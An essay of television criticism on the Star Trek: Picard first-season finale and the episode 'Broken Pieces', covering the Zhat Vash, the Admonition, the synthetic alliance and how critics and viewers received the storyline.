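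Jurati frees Picard, who is dying of a brain disease, and they fly La Sirena up against the Romulans. He tells Soji over the radio that his life is his gift to her. Jurati projects hundreds of false copies of the ship to draw the Romulans' fire. When they hit the real one, Soji cries out and stops for a second. Picard's willingness to die has moved her, but it doesn't change her decision. She finishes the beacon, and a red ring opens in the sky.

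Then Riker arrives with a Starfleet fleet and places the planet under Federation protection. Picard has Jurati give him a drug that will hasten his death but keep him conscious, and he speaks to Soji on an open channel so that both fleets can hear. He argues that if the Federation wanted to destroy her, it would have joined the Romulans and would be aiming at her now, and he says he trusts her to make the right choice. Mechanical tentacles are already at the opening when Soji smashes the controls and closes it. Oh withdraws. Before he dies, Picard tells Soji that he gave her a choice, adding, "Not being the Destroyer was up to you."

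When Picard first asks Soji to stop, accepting his word would probably mean letting the Romulans kill her family. By the time she does stop, Starfleet has put its ships between her and the Romulans, and she can see that its weapons are aimed at them. Picard's trust probably counts for a lot, and his sacrifice shows that he means it, but trusting him is reasonably safe only once the fleet has arrived.

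### How far the Zhat Vash were right

The Zhat Vash were wrong about who sent the Admonition and whom it was for. The finale never confirms that a lost civilization left it as a warning, or shows how such a civilization died. The Zhat Vash were also wrong to think that advanced synths would bring the Destroyers merely by existing.

The Zhat Vash's worst mistake was that their efforts to prevent the prophecy made it more likely to come true. They staged the Mars attack, which turned the Federation against synths and drove Maddox into hiding, where he and Soong raised a colony that had every reason to distrust outsiders. They had Jana killed, which gave her sister Sutra a grievance. Oh then put the alliance's message in Jurati's mind, and Jurati carried it to Coppelius. Oh followed with a fleet, and that threat made the alliance's offer of help attractive to the synths.

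They could reply that Aia was always there, made conspicuous by its eight suns, and that some other synth might have found the message if they hadn't guarded it. That is possible, but if Data had gone there as a Starfleet officer, he would have received an offer of protection against his own friends, which he would hardly have accepted.

Still, something out there could end organic life, and the synths did call it. Trekking with Dennis' *Et in Arcadia Ego* concedes that the Zhat Vash were "in a sense, right". Rios was also right to worry, because Soji could have gotten everyone killed, and they survived because she chose not to. Her choice doesn't bind anyone else, and the colony now knows how to call the alliance, which is still waiting. Soong knocks Sutra unconscious when he discovers how Saga died, but the season doesn't show what happens to her afterwards.

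By the last scene the Federation has lifted the synth ban, and Soji is free to travel. Metawitches wondered how it did this so quickly, when it should first have investigated the Mars attack, Coppelius and the alliance. In TrekToday's *Chabon Answers Fan Questions About Star Trek*, Chabon says the gap before that scene was long enough "for loose ends to be tied up", and for Jurati "to hire a lawyer". He also says that Narek, who disappears after the fight at the beacon, was supposed to go into Federation custody, but the moment was lost in editing.

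The official reason for the ban on synths was gone once Oh's part in the Mars attack was known. But the Federation had just gained a much better reason to fear synths than the Mars attack had given it. Perhaps it concluded that outlawing them had helped cause the crisis, which would be sensible, though no character says so on screen.

### What the writers wanted from the ending

The writers talked mostly about whether synths deserve to live. Chabon told The Hollywood Reporter, in remarks that TrekCore collected, that they had planned early on for Picard to die and return in a synthetic body, though they discussed about 25 possible endings before settling on the details. The season had presented synthetic beings as sentient, with a right to exist. Chabon said that if Picard was going to stand up for that, "he needs to prove it with his life."

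Akiva Goldsman, who directed both parts of the finale, told Paste that *Star Trek* is always about empathy and that synths were this season's "other". He described making Picard synthetic as a test of whether the audience would "feel differently about him". He saw the alliance as more of a traditional monster, a "lurking hulking thing which lives behind the walls of the world". He would have liked to show its body, but the production ran out of time and showed only the tentacles.

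Picard's new body is a rather easy test of empathy. Soong and Jurati designed it to die at about the age he would have reached without the disease. They also gave him no new powers, so viewers can accept this synth without considering what Rios asked on the bridge.

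## How critics and viewers received it

The first reviews of "Broken Pieces" appeared within about a week of the episode. Reviewers didn't yet know that the Admonition was an invitation to synths, so they judged it as a warning, which is how the Zhat Vash understood it. They disagreed about whether the episode was good, but nearly all remarked on how much exposition it contained.

### An hour of answers

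Chabon planned for the eighth episode to clear up the season's mysteries so that the finale could focus on how the answers affected the characters.

Den of Geek's reviewer gave the episode 4 out of 5, finding the answers slightly disappointing but loving the scene in which Raffi gets them from five holograms who each have part of Rios's memory. TrekMovie's reviewer normally dislikes expository scenes but thought this episode needed one. She ranked it among the strongest episodes so far and didn't find the links between Raffi's theory and Rios's past contrived. The reviewer at Jammer's Reviews also counted it among the season's better episodes, partly because the characters solve the puzzle by talking it through, as the crew of *The Next Generation* used to.

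TechRadar gave the episode four stars. Its reviewer liked the revelations less than a quiet scene in which Picard tells Soji about Data over dinner. Picard remembers him as brave, curious and gentle, and says he made the crew laugh except when he was trying to. Soji has just learned that she is synthetic, and she seems reassured to hear about another synth from someone who was fond of him.

Zack Handlen, The A.V. Club's reviewer, gave the episode a C and called it the show's worst yet, though he had thought "Nepenthe" excellent a week earlier. He was most annoyed by how small the revelations made the universe feel. The season's one set of villains is behind practically everything, Ramdha raised Narissa and Narek, and Rios once met Soji's double. Handlen felt he was watching "about ten people running around doing things and they all know each other". Many of his readers thought he was being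 unfair. One said the conversation about Data would have made the whole episode worthwhile even if the rest had been as bad as Handlen claimed.

The coincidence about Rios bothered people who otherwise enjoyed the episode. Richard Edwards, reviewing it for GamesRadar+, thought Santiago Cabrera played Rios's past beautifully, and he called the idea of an eight-star warning sign "truly ingenious". But he couldn't believe that Picard had happened to hire the one Starfleet veteran who had met an android like Soji. A commenter at Jammer's Reviews made the same complaint but decided he didn't care, because the character work was good enough. The complaint is fair, and the writers could easily have addressed it by having Raffi choose Rios because his old ship had turned up in her research.

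The other common complaint was that the episode packed in too much. Edwards's headline was "Information overload". Snowden, at Space.com, described the episode as overflowing and thought it felt like two episodes in one. Gizmodo Australia's reviewer thought its many events barely had time to sink in. Dylan Phillips, who gave it 60 out of 100 at Keith Loves Movies, called it "exposition-drenched".

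Three reviews got details of the backstory wrong, which suggests that it was hard to follow. Film Inquiry's critic mistakenly thought the Zhat Vash had moved the eight suns. TechRadar's recap has Picard placing the catastrophe 200,000 centuries ago, but he says 200,000 years. Den of Geek's reviewer described the Admonition as a vision of the future, although Jurati says in the episode that it happened long ago. Casual viewers probably had trouble with the backstory too.

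Chris Bryant (2020), in *Amazon UK TV review*, called the Zhat Vash conspiracy "a complete let-down" and gave the episode 5 for writing, 6 for mythology and 5 for character. He thought its explanation of the conspiracy was circular, because it showed only that a secret society fears synthetic life. That isn't quite right, since the order's members fear synthetic life after having seen a civilization die. But at this point in the season the audience has only the members' horror to go on, which doesn't make the reason for it much clearer.

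A week later, The A.V. Club's *Soji finds her way home on a disappointing Star Trek* was slightly kinder about the "flailing" of "Broken Pieces", suggesting that perhaps the ideas weren't fundamentally bad and the writers just hadn't worked out how to fit everything into ten episodes.

### Fear, bigotry and nuclear waste

Critics who wrote about the episode's treatment of artificial intelligence mostly agreed that it was on Soji's side. Ryan Britt, writing for SYFY Wire, thought it differed from the usual cautionary tales about robot apocalypses. He liked that the Zhat Vash were driven only by fear, with no elaborate scheme. He suggested that Narissa, who has lost her surrogate mother to madness, is probably less evil than deeply afraid. The heroes are afraid too. Jurati has received the same vision, and neither Raffi nor Rios trusts Soji aboard the ship. Britt thought the episode was about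 how far each of them will act on that fear.

When Rios wonders whether the Romulans are right, Picard tells him that the future is still theirs to write. Britt took this as a slightly metafictional remark in which Picard treats fear of AI as a worry of the past. He added that stories of robot revolution may be "a little played out". He also connected the episode to "The Measure of a Man", in which Picard told a court that Starfleet existed to seek out new life and that Data was an example of it. In "Broken Pieces", Jurati, Maddox's successor, meets an android who asks if she is a person, and Britt thought that anyone open and curious would clearly say yes.

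Britt captures the mood of the episode very well, but Picard is more careful than Britt suggests. In the same speech he grants that the Zhat Vash "may be right about what happened 200,000 years ago". Picard's optimism encouraged one commenter at Jammer's Reviews to think it "very clear" that the finale wouldn't be about preventing an AI apocalypse, but in the finale two weeks later, mechanical tentacles came out of the sky. Another commenter on the same page had guessed better, imagining that the Zhat Vash might turn out to be right and that this would be a hilarious insult to Picard.

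Gavia Baker-Whitelaw, in her recap for the Daily Dot, saw the Zhat Vash as paranoid, almost cult-like bigots who are certain that Soji is "basically the antichrist". She thought the big reveal worked because it wasn't really a twist. Viewers already knew that the order feared synths, and the episode showed them how that fear had spread. The attack on Mars made the Federation hate androids, and she argued that this hatred then extended to outsiders such as the Romulan refugees. She concluded that the season now convincingly explained how a decent society had slid into open discrimination.

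Baker-Whitelaw compared the Admonition to the warnings designed for nuclear waste sites. Waste can stay dangerous for ten thousand years, and by then nobody may remember our civilization, let alone read its languages. A marker therefore has to frighten strangers away even if they can't understand what the danger is. She found the Admonition horribly effective at this because it conveys almost nothing except emotion. It drove the mild-mannered Jurati to kill someone, yet the Zhat Vash have no reliable facts about what they fear.

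This is the most useful comparison any reviewer made, and it can go further than she took it. A warning that conveys only dread gives its readers no way to tell whether the danger has passed, or whether they have mistaken something harmless for it. A waste marker is also meant only to keep people away, whereas the Zhat Vash came home from Aia and started killing. The eight suns would make a poor waste marker, because they are why the curious Romulans went there.

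Her contrast between the Zhat Vash's terror and Soji, who presents no visible threat, is less convincing because Soji takes over Rios's ship in this episode. The Christian Research Institute's *Star Trek: Picard and Transhumanism* considers the same portrayal from the opposing position, that an android is a product and not a person. It remarks that the series casts those who view synthetic life negatively as narrow-minded, intolerant zealots. The story does make that view hard to respect, since everyone who argues for it on screen either belongs to the Zhat Vash or has had the order's vision forced on her.

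### Why only androids?

Jammer's Reviews objected that the danger should also apply to holograms and ship's computers, a point that came up repeatedly. It suggested that the trouble with androids might be their potential to become human in nearly every way, as Soji has, but then asked why becoming human should be calamitous. It answered "how very 21st century of you" to the possibility that the fear is of synths deciding to replace us.

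The ban on synths leaves holograms legal. In *One More Adventure* (2020), on Asking the Wrong Questions, Abigail Nussbaum wrote that a distinction between androids and self-aware holograms might have been excusable in 1987 but now feels "positively arcane". In the comments below her essay, she recalled that *Star Trek: Voyager* had shown holograms forced to do manual labor, and pointed out that Rios crews his ship with holograms while nobody wonders what they would say if they had a choice. She thought the season focused on whether synths are good or evil, when the harder question is whether you may enslave an intelligent being because you made it for a job.

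"Broken Pieces" makes this inconsistency worse by portraying its holograms so fondly. They joke, bicker, worry about Rios and help Raffi solve the mystery. The Federation has banned the mindless android workers of Mars but still allows the sale of holograms that can hold a conversation. Frightened people might well write such a law after an android attack, but the omission is harder to explain for the Zhat Vash, who have had centuries to think about the threat.

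### The Mass Effect problem

Handlen wrote sarcastically that he was "very glad" to have waited so long to learn that the Romulans feared "basically the plot of the *Mass Effect* trilogy". A reader at Jammer's Reviews, who liked the episode, also thought of those games when he heard that crossing a threshold would attract something bad. In *Mass Effect*, ancient machines called the Reapers return about every fifty thousand years to wipe out advanced organic life. The hero learns of them from a lost people's beacon that forces visions of slaughter into the mind. In the third game, the player learns that the Reapers do this because they think organic beings will always build machines that destroy their makers.

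The finale made *Picard* more like *Mass Effect* by showing huge machines on the other side of a portal in the sky. But the synthetic alliance claims to protect synths from their makers, while the Reapers claim to save organic life from the machines it builds.

Edwards, at GamesRadar+, was reminded of the remade *Battlestar Galactica*, in which humanlike machines rise against the people who built them and the characters say that it has all happened before. He guessed that Data's evil brother Lore might be the Destroyer. Edwards had focused on a rebellion by machines against their makers, while Handlen had noticed the threat from outside. Both readings of "Broken Pieces" were reasonable, but the finale was much closer to Handlen's.

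### After the finale

Critics generally liked the season as a whole. On Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of 252 reviews were positive, and Metacritic gives it 76 out of 100 based on 27 critics. But the ending disappointed some writers who had thought hard about the synths. DeCandido, in *I noticed a little turbulence*, was let down that they turned out to be evil, and the Los Angeles Review of Books blog called the season "largely forgettable".

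Nussbaum was angrier. Picard had offered to evacuate the colony and argue its case. Everyone agreed that this wasn't a great option, but she thought it was so plainly better than galactic genocide that treating the choice as a dilemma was "obscene". It seemed to her that Soji and the others, by choosing the beacon, proved what the bigots had said about them all season. That seems too harsh on Soji, who had a Romulan fleet on the way and only Picard's promise of help. But it is a largely fair criticism of the plot, because the writers had spent eight episodes showing that synths deserve trust and then had nearly a whole town of them agree to an extermination.

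Nussbaum also disagreed, in effect, with Baker-Whitelaw about the Federation. She thought Oh's guilt looked like a way of shifting the blame to an "Outside Agitator". One of her commenters added that false-flag plots tend to do this because they turn a question about institutions into a hunt for masterminds. Picard does tell Rios that Oh needed other people to give in to fear, but the season never introduces those people or shows them being held to account.

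*Star Trek: Picard's Beautiful Failure of Imagination*, at Christ and Pop Culture, defends the ending. Its critic found the season a delight and admitted that fear of the synths "isn't baseless", given Sutra's plans. Picard knowingly risks all sentient life so that Soji can choose, and his trust turns out to be correct. Anyone who admires this has to admire the gamble as well as the result, though it endangered several trillion people who weren't consulted.

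The most searching criticism of the Admonition came from Damien Williams, who writes on machine consciousness at A Future Worth Thinking About. He had wanted a *Star Trek* series about machine minds since at least 2014 and liked most of this one, but he objected to the Admonition's message. He thought it was half right, because people keep telling a story in which they create new life, become afraid and try to destroy it, and perhaps learn better. He called the other half, that the creations must therefore kill their makers, a "self-fulfilling" myth of obsolescence and compared it to the story of Oedipus. A king hears that his son will kill him and has the baby abandoned, so the boy grows up not knowing his father and kills him on the road. Williams says the synthetic alliance tells this story from the son's side.

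Williams also thought the show had betrayed *Star Trek*'s old respect for minds unlike our own. The franchise accepts machines most readily when they try to be human, as Data did. *Voyager*'s holographic doctor, who wanted rights and control over his own program but had no wish to be human, found acceptance harder to win. If the writers insisted on telling this story, Williams would have liked them to present holograms as an even greater threat than synths. Instead, he felt, viewers come away accepting Soji's people as some of the good ones and never question the logic of the message. He preferred a 1994 episode of *The Next Generation* in which the Enterprise itself develops a mind. Picard lets it finish what it is doing because it grew out of the crew's own records and fantasies, and he thinks he can trust the result if their conduct was honorable.

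Williams's plot summary has one mistake. He says the Romulans stare into a crack in space and time, but in the episode they touch a device that holds stored memories. The difference matters a little, because nobody on Aia could have questioned a recording. But it barely weakens his main argument, because the synths later open a real passage to the alliance and no one tries to talk to whatever is coming through.

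The finale challenges the myth more than he acknowledges. Riker's fleet protects the synths and Soji shuts the beacon, so neither half of the prophecy comes true. He is much more convincing about the alliance, which the characters treat only as a monster. Every synth the Federation welcomes at the end, including Picard, has a human shape.

Rosen (2021), in the health humanities journal *Synapsis*, described Dahj and Soji as Data's "artificial progeny", or at least as the product of material from his remaining cells. Nussbaum had called it "extremely creepy" that Maddox, after losing the case over Data's body, built new androids out of what was left of him, and complained that nobody in the series ever acknowledges this.

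### What became of the synthetic alliance

The later seasons did not return to the alliance. In the second, released in 2022, Picard traveled back to Los angeles in 2024, and the season ended with a spatial anomaly that threatened all life in its sector. Trekking with Dennis theorized that the alliance had caused it. Many powers in *Star Trek* could have been responsible, but the alliance stood out among those introduced in *Picard*. The season did not give that explanation, and *Must It Always Have Galactic Import* (2022) complained that the anomaly was "dropped in out of nowhere". Jurati, who had once killed a man because she was terrified of synthetic life, ended the season as a gentler kind of Borg Queen.

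The enemies in the third season (2023) were the shape-shifting Changelings and then the Borg. /Film's *Picard Season 3's Biggest Abandoned Plotline* found this switch ridiculous. Data came back in a new body, combined with Lore and Altan Soong. Reactor's *I Want a New Adventure* counted his return among the best things in the season, but asked why the writers hadn't used his "metaphorical daughters" or their planet after the first season had spent so long on the rights of synths.

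In July 2025, Trekking with Dennis published an article on the series' abandoned and unfinished storylines. The article acknowledged that some of the characters had been unpopular and that the writers sometimes had an excuse for moving on, but in this case they had left the Admonition's invitation to exterminate organic life open. Nussbaum pointed out in 2020 that any synth could still find the message and send the signal, and that at least one community had been willing to do so.
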